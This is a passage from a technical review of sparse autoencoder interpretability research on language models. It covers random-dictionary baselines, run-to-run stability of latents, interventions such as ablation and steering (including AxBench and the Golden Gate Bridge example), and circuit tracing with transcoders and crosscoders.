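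### How much a soft-frozen latent can learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds restrictive, but it leaves a lot of room. If *r* is a latent's random starting direction, training can move the latent to

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where *u* is any direction of length 1 at right angles to *r*. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and a random direction in that space is nearly at right angles to any particular feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore point *u* almost exactly at the feature, which gives the latent a similarity of about 0.6 to it, thirty times the chance level.

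Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of lying within the range of any latent, and infer that the soft-frozen decoder can't align with features except by luck. That inference is right if alignment means a similarity of 0.8, but a latent at 0.6 has still learned something about the feature, and its encoder row can learn without restriction. The soft-frozen results are therefore weaker evidence than results from a dictionary that could learn nothing. A stricter limit of 0.95 is more informative because it shrinks the learned part from 0.6 to about 0.31, and with that limit causal editing still scored 0.68 and probing 0.64.

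The fully frozen versions also learn something. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and interpretability and probing scores depend on this, so a version with a frozen decoder can do well on both by training its encoder in the ordinary way. The frozen encoder is therefore the stricter control for these two measures. It did worse, and only about 30 percent of its latents had names that scored above 0.7. Its probing score of 0.64 is still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since a few of its tens of thousands of random detectors will match almost any property by chance.

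Causal editing scores also have a floor of about 0.5, because an edit that changes nothing fails completely on one half of the score and succeeds on the other. Measured from that floor, the frozen decoder keeps about a quarter of the trained dictionary's advantage, and the frozen encoder keeps nearly two thirds. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, the baselines nearly matched fully trained dictionaries, mostly because the edits hardly worked with any of them. Even the trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53.

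Over three runs per setting, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Three runs are too few to treat the remaining comparisons as ties. The results support judging each score by its margin over a random baseline, which is often much smaller than the score. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of autoencoder train all three baselines alongside it.

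### Dictionaries for untrained models

Another null test randomises the language model instead of the dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They then trained TopK autoencoders on the activations and used Llama 3.1 70B to name 100 latents from each.

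In the largest model, names for latents of the randomised versions scored about as well on fuzzing as names for latents of the trained model. In a control that kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, names scored close to chance. High scores evidently required each token to have a consistent input vector, but did not require a trained model.

The reason may be that a random network passes on structure that is already in the text. Suppose the vectors entering a layer are sparse sums, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z lists their strengths. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix W outputs Wx = (WD)z, which keeps the same sparse strengths but changes the directions. An autoencoder can find that structure as it would in a trained model. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random layers with a nonlinearity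 make activations look sparser than their inputs. They did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

Other interpretability researchers accepted the result but argued that the scoring pipeline partly explains it. A latent that activates on only one token is the easiest kind to name, and a judge given that token will make few mistakes. If a random model's dictionary consists largely of such latents, it will score well without containing anything abstract.

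Heap and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. For each latent, they calculated the entropy of its activity over different tokens, which is zero if all the activity falls on one token and rises as it spreads over more. In trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it was usually lower and did not increase in this way. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had similarly found many single-token latents in a one-layer model with random weights, along with others that they could not make much sense of. Automated scores did differ between the trained and random versions of that small model, and Heap and colleagues also found larger gaps between trained and randomised models when the models were smaller.

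The average naming score therefore covers both latents that reflect the vocabulary and latents that reflect what the model has learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that this average can't show whether dictionaries for trained models contain more than those for random models.

### Repeating the training run

If a dictionary reflects the model, training it again from a different random start should produce mostly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on the output of an MLP block in Pythia-160M. The two runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

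Latents have no natural order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs the latents in two dictionaries one to one, making the average similarity as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by detector row and matching by dictionary direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Only 42 percent of latents were shared. With nine runs, about 35 percent of the latents in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, two runs shared 30 percent of their latents.

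Latents without a partner tended to have lower-scoring names, but many were still readable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.87. The most similar latent in the other run, with a similarity of only 0.10, was active on characters embedded in longer words. A single run probably misses some readable latents that another run would find.

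Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. On Pythia-160M, their TopK dictionaries reached an average similarity of 0.80 between matched latents. The two results are less contradictory than they look, because an average of 0.80 is possible even if a fifth of the latents have no counterpart, and Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size, with settings chosen for high consistency. They also found that common latents recur more reliably. The average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent group but 0.51 for the rarest, so someone looking for a rare behaviour would be relying on the least reproducible part of the dictionary.

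The studies disagree about which type of autoencoder is most stable across training runs. Song and colleagues got the best results from TopK and BatchTopK, while Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty. The largest comparison supports Paulo and Belrose's finding. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and checked how often each latent reappeared in the other 95, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of runs, and 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. With an L1 penalty, 81 percent were stable and almost none were unstable, but the dictionary explained 83 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for TopK.

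Chance cannot explain this much agreement. Two latents that each have a similarity of 0.6 to the same feature, and nothing else in common, have a similarity of only 0.36 to each other. For their similarity to each other to exceed 0.7, each must have a similarity of about 0.84 to the shared feature. The recurring latents in GPT-2 must therefore have moved much further from their random starts than a typical soft-frozen latent can.

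Stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which naming scores fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, latents could still get high detection scores, but the share of stable latents fell sharply.

Published dictionaries can hide the problem. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Another group found that latents in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 match well, but some of that agreement may come from the shared seed.

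### Are there canonical units?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, set out three conditions for latents to be the basic, or canonical, units of a model. The set must be unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Repeated training runs test uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

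To test for completeness, the researchers trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 latents, then added latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the error falls, the added latent contributes information that the smaller dictionary lacked. For example, the 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure" with no close relative in the 768-latent dictionary. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the stitched dictionary includes it twice. In that case, the researchers had to replace the old latents with the new one. A cosine similarity of 0.7 to the nearest existing latent roughly separated the two cases. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents were new, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

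Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several in the smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations. To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. It divided a latent for Einstein into more general parts, and one for rugby into sports activities, sports leagues, words starting with R, and Ireland. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

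The second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of each latent. It was also trained to favor sparse descriptions, as the first was. The result shows that latents can be split into readable parts, but not that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from them. The model could have a separate direction for Einstein that lies close to those for scientists and Germany.

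Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping the one that suits the task.

### Several descriptions of the same space

Two dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations exactly without sharing any latents. Suppose part of an activation varies freely in a plane, with no preferred direction. Four latents pointing at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees can rebuild every point exactly, with at most two active at once. So can four latents at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. The closest directions in the two sets have a similarity of 0.71. In four dimensions, two sets of eight latents can each rebuild every point even though no pair across the sets has a similarity above 0.5, so matching would find no shared latents.

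Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in GPT-2. Individual unstable latents rarely reappeared across runs, but together they occupied largely the same region each time, and that region had fewer effective dimensions than the one occupied by the stable latents. In artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a shared plane, autoencoders reliably recovered the 80 ordinary features, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable latent.

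Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four unstable latents for every stable one to account for the unstable ones being active less often. The names given to unstable latents tended to describe word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while the names for stable latents more often described phrases and broader groups of meaning.

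Instability therefore refutes the strong claim that a single training run lists the features a model uses, but it does not show that individual latents are meaningless. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic description is more useful if it is stable, because explanations built from latents are hard to check when the latents change from run to run. However, one of their results on synthetic data supports the pragmatic view. When a dictionary had twice as many latents as there were features, its similarity to the true directions was 0.95, but two runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other because each run found different, individually good matches.

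Whether the choice of description matters depends on the question. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained autoencoders on small networks that solve physics equations and found an average similarity of about 0.35 between runs, which the paper attributes to "different but equally valid decompositions". The paper also reports that its measure of where causal effects are concentrated remained stable, but it compared retrained physics networks, not retrained autoencoders, so this result doesn't directly show that conclusions hold when the dictionary changes.

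### Making runs agree

The simplest remedy is to combine several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After a short period of further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and was more stable. Training a single dictionary for longer helped less. The share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8 percent, even with 10 billion training tokens.

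*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse strengths for each activation. It then re-estimates the strengths of the active latents without the L1 penalty to undo shrinkage. A further loss term penalizes latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction. On two small language models and two image models, dictionaries from different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, which is 17.6 percent above the average of six types of autoencoder but only 1.9 percent above the best of them. The gain in similarity was larger for the strengths, at 13.3 percent over the best alternative.

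In Choi and colleagues' synthetic data, dictionaries that agreed more across runs were also closer to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement is therefore a useful sign of accuracy when the true directions are unknown, though runs can also agree on a shared mistake such as absorption. On the language models, the greater consistency did not clearly improve sparse probing results. The search also uses more compute than an encoder, and they have not tested it on models with billions of parameters. Bricken and colleagues were wary of stronger algorithms of this kind.

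## Replacing, removing and amplifying latents in a running model

Most of the tests described so far don't change the language model's activations. To learn whether a latent affects the model's behavior, researchers have to change an activation while the model is running and observe the output. They can replace the activation with its reconstruction, remove a latent from it, or amplify one. Each intervention can show something different, and a dictionary that does well on one may do badly on another.

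### Putting the reconstruction back

The replacement loss is the increase in the model's prediction error when its later layers continue from the reconstruction x̂ instead of the real activation x. The best-known result is still from 2024, when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at a single layer, five sixths of the way through the model, and its performance fell to that of a model trained with 10 percent of its compute. That figure reflects the effect of only one reconstruction. Replacing whole MLP blocks, as researchers do when they trace circuits, is a harder test.

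Gao and colleagues found that squared error and replacement loss follow a power law at a fixed level of sparsity, so squared error is a good guide to replacement loss for dictionaries that differ only in size. The relation can fail to hold when the number of active latents changes after training. Gao and colleagues also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need larger dictionaries to reach the same squared error, and that the error falls more slowly as those dictionaries grow.

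A low replacement loss shows that the reconstruction keeps most of the information later layers need, but not that the individual latents are the right ones, because later layers receive only the sum. In the earlier example of a plane with no preferred direction, both sets of four latents have a replacement loss of zero.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder's reconstruction errors disturb the model's predictions more than random errors of the same length do, which suggests they aren't harmless noise. In a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, Gurnee found that they changed the next-token probabilities 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, repeated the test on OpenLLaMA-3B, an open 3-billion-parameter model, and got a factor of about 3.

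A factor above 1 can arise without anything unusual in the activations. A random error is nearly at right angles to any direction that the model uses, but if a dictionary has no latent for some property, its error can lie entirely along that property's direction. A factor above 1 does mean that the part the dictionary misses contains information the model uses.

Claflin also tried to predict the errors from the active latents. The predictor had a linear part and a part that multiplied pairs of latents. It removed about 23 percent of the squared error, and the factor of 3 fell to 2.1. Claflin hypothesizes that models store how concepts combine alongside the concepts themselves, so that "surprise" with "birthday" gives joy and "surprise" with "diagnosis" gives anxiety. But the linear part supplied 95.5 percent of the correction, and Claflin accepts that a much larger autoencoder might learn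 some of that. Training the autoencoder and the predictor together cut the disturbance to the model's predictions by about half, though the combined network has more parameters than the autoencoder alone, which may explain some of the gain.

### The arithmetic of an edit

Suppose someone sets one latent to zero and passes the edited strengths through the decoder. The output will then change for two reasons, the edit and the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by adding the error back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the steps. They compute the error e = x − x̂, set latent *f* to a chosen strength α, decode, and add e. All the other latents cancel, leaving

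x_new = x + (α − z_f) d_f

where z_f is the latent's original strength and d_f is its dictionary direction. Take the activation (3, 4) and a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 2. Removing the latent means setting α = 0, which gives (1.8, 2.4). Amplifying it to α = 10 gives (7.8, 10.4). Removal and amplification are the same operation with different values of α.

The formula also means that any error in the latent's direction carries over into the edited activation. Suppose *p* and *q* are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the next layer reads *p* but ignores *q*. An autoencoder has merged them into one latent with direction 0.6*p* + 0.8*q*. On a text whose activation is 5*q*, the latent has strength 4, and removing it leaves 1.8*q* − 2.4*p*. The component along *p* has changed from 0 to −2.4, so the model's output changes even though the model never used *q*.

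### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A latent is necessary for a behaviour if removing it weakens the behaviour. It is sufficient if switching it on produces the behaviour where the latent is normally inactive. An intervention is specific if the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. Specificity matters because an edit that wrecks the model will also remove the behaviour, which can make the latent look necessary when it isn't.

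Removing the apostrophe latent in Pythia-70M, as described earlier, tested its necessity and specificity. Gao and colleagues ran a similar test on whole dictionaries, measuring whether removing one latent changes the scores of a few possible next tokens or many. The effects were generally concentrated on fewer tokens in larger dictionaries and, up to a point, in dictionaries with more latents active at once.

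A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret. Because of absorption, another latent may carry the same information on that token.

### Full and partial suppression

Removing a concept usually means editing many latents at once. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared ways of doing this on five labelled datasets, which covered parts of speech, named entities, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. Full masking sets every latent that is highly active on the target concept to zero. Their own partial method, called APP, asks how likely it is that a particular strength came from the target concept:

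π(z) = p(z | target) / Σ p(z | concept), summed over all the concepts

It then multiplies the strength by 1 − π(z) if z is within 2.5 standard deviations of the latent's average for the target. Suppose a latent has strength 50, a strength that is three times as common in sports news as in business news and never occurs in the other two topics. If sports is the target, π is 0.75 and the strength falls to 12.5. A strength that occurs only in business news would not change.

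The main score is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. A second score is calculated the same way from the model's confidence. The table gives results for news topics on Gemma 2 2B. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so a smaller increase is better.

| What the edit changes | Method | Accuracy score | Confidence score | Increase in perplexity |
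|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries of the hidden state | Full masking | 0.10 | 0.08 | 16.9 |
| Entries of the hidden state | APP | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 65,000 latents | Full masking | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.8 |
| 65,000 latents | APP | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Fully masking latents does as well as APP on accuracy, but its confidence score is almost zero, which means the model's confidence fell about as much on the other topics as on the target. On parts of speech, full masking lowered accuracy equally on the target and the other classes in all four dictionaries tested. One likely reason is that the classes share latents. In a dictionary with 16,000 latents, about 18 percent of the 80 latents most active on each part of speech were common to all four classes, and zeroing those damages every class.

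Across the Gemma experiments, APP worked better on latents than on the model's hidden state in 38 of 40 comparisons. With full masking, working on latents was better in only 19 of 40, about what chance would produce. The benefit of the dictionary therefore depended on the method used with it. APP also needs labelled examples of every concept, so its success isn't due to the dictionary alone.

The base model is also a weaker baseline than it sounds. Fereidouni and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single entry of a layer's hidden-state vector, not a hidden unit of an MLP block, and there is little reason to expect such entries to correspond to concepts.

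### Latents that predict errors and latents that cause answers

A latent may be active whenever a model is about to make a mistake, even if it doesn't contribute to the mistake. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), an audit using multiple-choice questions, separated predicting a mistake from contributing to it. The audit used the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, and eight datasets on subjects such as science, medicine and common misconceptions. Each question appeared in several formats and with its answers in several orders.

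The latents did predict errors. At the last token of the prompt, classifiers using up to 1,000 latents reached an average AUROC of 0.715. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

Many of the predictive latents tracked something superficial, such as the letter of the correct answer or the style of the prompt. Nourbakhsh and colleagues screened these out, along with latents that gave inconsistent evidence, leaving 2,205 of 81,304 candidates. They kept the best 300 and chose 55 of those by checking how each latent's direction lined up with the output weights for the competing answers. They edited these 55 one at a time, setting each to zero, to its average, or to 1, 2 or 4 standard deviations above its current strength. For comparison, they made the same edits to randomly chosen active latents.

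Editing the chosen latents at the tokens of the question or the answer options moved the gap between the correct answer and its strongest rival by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.146 for random latents. It corrected 0.189 percent of wrong answers, compared with 0.058 percent for random latents. The difference is statistically clear, but the effect is tiny. In 41,280 interventions, the edits corrected 35 answers and made 36 right answers wrong. At the last token of the prompt, editing the chosen latents moved the gap less than editing random ones did.

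The direction of the effects was also unstable. The same latent could favour the correct answer in one format and a wrong answer in another. A stronger edit consistently had a larger effect in only about half of the cases.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted an earlier method, HalluSAE, which selects latents for detecting false answers. Its classifier had an AUROC of 0.775, but classifiers built from random latents reached 0.761. Changing its latents moved the gap by 1.76 on average, far more than changing the others, but did not correct detectably more answers. Of the latents its classifier relied on, 95.5 percent failed the screening for superficial patterns.

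Errors may still have readable causes, because each edit in these experiments changed only one latent in a small model, and a mistake may depend on many latents together. Some mistakes also come from missing knowledge, which no edit of this kind could supply. But a latent that predicts mistakes clearly isn't always a good place to correct them.

### Steering and the Golden Gate Bridge

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. With a sparse autoencoder, the direction is a latent's column of the decoder. Researchers either clamp the latent to a fixed strength, as in the formula above, or add a fixed multiple of the direction to whatever is already there:

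x_new = x + s · m_f · d_f

Here m_f is a typical scale for the latent, often its highest recorded strength, and s is the steering factor. The edit usually applies to every token, so it influences each word the model generates.

In the most famous example, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its highest recorded strength. When asked about its physical form, the model normally answered that it was an AI and had no body, but with the latent clamped it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The group also steered the model with latents for more abstract subjects, including deception and flattery.

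The bridge experiment is striking because the latent's name, which came from texts that activate it, correctly predicted the effect on the model's answers. But the experiment tested only one latent, chosen for its clear meaning, at a strength that never occurs in ordinary text. The researchers acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to judge whether their latents capture the model's computations.

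### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well steering works in general and whether something simpler would work better, which a few examples can't show. It uses 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, taken from the automatically written names of Gemma Scope latents. For each concept, a language model wrote examples, half of them containing the concept, to train the supervised methods in the comparison.

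To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it work the concept into its answers. Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0. A method therefore can't score well by repeating "bridge" endlessly or by ignoring the concept. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the best of 14 steering factors, then measured the score on five others.

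| Method | How it steers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A language model writes an instruction to include the concept | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning adds small trained matrices to the model's weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Adds a direction trained both to detect the concept and to produce it | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.239 |
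| Sparse autoencoder | Adds the latent's decoder direction | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Adds the direction that a classifier learned for detecting the concept | 0.098 |

The difference in means scored higher than the autoencoder, even though it takes one subtraction to compute. Its advantage was less pronounced on individual concepts, where it won 58.7 percent of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win.

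Detection performance was a poor predictor of steering performance. The linear probe was among the best detectors, with an AUROC of 0.940, yet it steered worse than the autoencoder. Wu and colleagues also used the labelled examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157.

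Wu and colleagues warned that the result was partly due to poor latent names. Automatically generated names tend to describe individual tokens and miss broader ideas. A latent with the wrong name will fail a test of whether it produces the named concept, even if it steers the model well towards something else.

### Would better latents close the gap?

Several groups replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that mainly reflect the input from latents that mainly affect the output. One latent in Gemma 2 2B was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it had no effect at moderate strengths and produced "school school school" at high strengths, as though the previous word had been "primary". Another latent promoted the word "hair", and amplifying it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence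 about a girl's messy hair.

To find output latents, Arad and colleagues multiply the latent's direction by the output weights and list the 20 tokens it should promote most. They then amplify the latent once, on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and check how far the best-placed of these tokens rises:

output score = P(after) − P(before), where P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

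Latents with high output scores were most common in the last third of the model, while latents in the first half mostly reflected the input. Few latents both reflected the input and had high output scores.

Arad and colleagues reran AxBench on Gemma 2 9B and discarded latents with low output scores. They report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's published scores, but their rerun scores were already higher than the published ones before they discarded any latents.

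| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | Published by AxBench | Rerun, all latents | Rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | LoRA, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.602 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.580 |

At layer 20, most of the gain came from choosing better latents. At layer 31, about three quarters of the gain appeared even without selecting latents, which Arad and colleagues suggest may be due to different instructions or an unstable judge. Discarding latents also removes their concepts from the average, whereas the LoRA score covers all the concepts. The fairest comparison is between the two columns from the rerun, which shows a real but smaller improvement.

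In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries with more readable latents steer better. They trained 90 dictionaries on three models and compared naming scores with steering scores. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more readable dictionary also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries and disappeared in the densest.

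They then selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, while selecting by Arad and colleagues' output score gave 0.233. They compared several groups of latents and kept the one that steered best, so the gain may be somewhat inflated. A dictionary's readability did not predict how much it gained from the selection.

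Jørgensen and Hansen also chose latents by meaning, but used forum tags instead of the latents' names. They collected posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics, and looked for latents that were active on posts with a given tag. They kept the 50 best matches that also passed a threshold on the output score. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored close to the published LoRA result in several forums, but below prompting. On the concept rating alone, it nearly matched prompting.

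Their most surprising result is that dropping the output score made little difference. Tags chosen only by looking at when a latent was active also described what it did when amplified. This seems to contradict Arad and colleagues, who found that when a latent is active is a poor guide to its effect in steering. The difference may be that these tags were better names, since they describe the subject of a whole post instead of single tokens.

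The claim of near parity with LoRA needs some caution because the two scores were measured on different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen tested well-matched, popular topics, such as baseball, and prompting also scored higher on these than on the AxBench concepts. Wu and colleagues report that AxBench chose the steering strength separately for each concept, rather than using one strength for all latents as Jørgensen and Hansen say, so a shared strength can't explain the difference.

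Two papers from later in 2026 support the view that the choice of latents matters and is still an unsolved problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice. Other latents with directions close to a trained probe's steer comparably well, which the paper connects to feature splitting. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), some latents did not respond to steering at any strength tested. In a 9-billion-parameter model, their share was 2.7 percent at layer 20 and 46 percent at layer 36, even after the researchers had discarded latents with almost no effect on the output.

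The replies show that AxBench's average of 0.165 understates what a well-chosen latent can do, but none shows latents steering better than a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting will be hard to match because instruction-tuned models are trained to follow prompts, and they call steering "controlled damage". They think steering is useful mainly in research, for checking whether a latent's name is right.

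### Influence and normal use

Even perfect steering would not show that the model uses the direction in ordinary text. Suppose the model's score for "bridge" as the next token is u · x, where x is the activation vector and u is a vector of output weights. Adding strength α along a direction d raises this score by α(u · d). If u · d is 0.1 and α is 50, the score rises by 5, which multiplies the odds of "bridge" by about 150. But if the latent's strength never exceeds 1 in ordinary text, it multiplies those odds by at most about 1.1 there.

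The effect of steering thus depends on the model's weights and the strength the researcher picks, not on how often or how strongly the latent is active. A direction that is never active in real text would steer equally well if it had the same dot product with u. The null tests also showed that partly random dictionaries can do well on causal editing. Selecting latents by their output scores doesn't solve this, because those scores also measure influence.

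Large edits also put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Later layers contain nonlinear steps, so an activation far outside the usual range can switch on neurons that play no part in normal processing. If a model calls itself a bridge when a latent is set to ten times its usual maximum, this may show only what the latent's direction does at that strength.

Smaller interventions on text where the latent is already active give better evidence of how the model normally uses it. Removing the latent's existing contribution should weaken the behaviour its name predicts, and raising the latent within its usual range should strengthen that behaviour. Making the same changes to random latents of similar strength should not have the same effect. Researchers can also set the latent to a value it takes on another real text, which keeps it within its normal range. Even a clean result shows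 only that the latent affects the output, and doesn't identify the later latents that respond to it and pass its effect on.

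## Tracing computation through sparse latents

Researchers trace circuits to find out which later latents respond to a change. A circuit consists of the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour and the connections between them. Sparse autoencoders are awkward for this because they describe the activations at one point in the model but not the computation that leads from one point to the next.

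### States and steps

Suppose one neuron in an MLP block computes ReLU(p + q − 1.5), where p is the strength of a "Texas" latent and q is the strength of a "capital" latent. The neuron writes its result along the direction of an "Austin" latent. An autoencoder trained on the stream before the block finds "Texas" and "capital", and another trained on the stream after the block finds "Austin", but neither contains the rule that connects the first two latents to the third. If p and q are both 1, removing "Texas" lowers "Austin" from 0.5 to 0. If "capital" is absent, removing "Texas" changes nothing. A real block has thousands of neurons that each mix many latents, so no fixed number describes how strongly one latent affects another across the block.

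One solution is to estimate the effects on particular prompts, as Samuel Marks, Can Rager and colleagues did in 2024 in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe a version of the method. They insert an autoencoder after every layer and add its reconstruction error back as a constant, so the model's output stays the same. They then take two prompts that differ in a detail that changes the answer, and score each latent:

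score = (strength on the changed prompt − strength on the original prompt) × slope

The slope is how fast the log-probability of the correct answer rises with the latent's strength. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all latents, and the latents with the largest scores form the circuit.

This estimate fails where the slope is zero. If "Texas" is at 1 and "capital" is at 0.4, the neuron in the example is off, so both slopes are zero, even though raising "capital" to 1 would switch it on. Averaging the slope over several points between the two prompts reduces the problem.

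A transcoder instead replaces the MLP block with something easier to read:

a = σ(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

Here x is the block's input, a lists the strengths of the latents, and σ is a sparse rule such as JumpReLU or TopK. Training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖², where y is the block's real output, while keeping few latents active. An autoencoder has the same structure but is trained to reproduce x. Each transcoder latent therefore detects a pattern in the block's input and adds a direction to the block's predicted output. In the example, one latent could replace the neuron, and its rule would be readable, since "Texas" and "capital" would each add 1 and the latent would activate when the total exceeded 1.5.

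Connections between layers also become simpler. Because the residual stream is a sum, an earlier latent *s* directly contributes a_s(d_s · e_t) to the pre-activation of a later latent *t*, up to a scaling factor. Here a_s is the activation of *s*, d_s is its dictionary direction, and e_t is the detector row of *t*. The dot product is the same on every prompt.

### Cross-layer transcoders and crosscoders

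When each layer has its own transcoder, the same concept often appears many times. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so older information fades in relative terms unless later blocks amplify it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) reports a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

They therefore used a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read from the stream at one layer but help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

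a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec,k→ℓ a_k, for k = 1, …, ℓ

In a model with three layers, a latent at layer 1 has three dictionary directions, one for each block's output, while a latent at layer 3 has only one. The loss sums the squared errors across all layers. The sparsity penalty uses the tanh function, which levels off for large values, so it does little to shrink strong latents.

A crosscoder is a relative of both methods. It reads the activations of several layers together and reconstructs all of them from a single set of latents:

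f = ReLU(Σ W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ + b)

x̂_ℓ = W_dec,ℓ f + b_ℓ

This also merges duplicates, but like an ordinary autoencoder, it describes states. Its latents depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, so they can't replace a step the model performs between those layers.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter circuits than per-layer transcoders. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. Seven steps involving Copenhagen in the per-layer circuit collapsed into latents at layer 1. But the per-layer circuit also showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other over several layers, which the shorter circuit left out. If the model does work that way, the shorter circuit describes it less accurately, a risk that Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

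The method also takes a lot of compute, because each latent needs a direction for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

### Building an attribution graph

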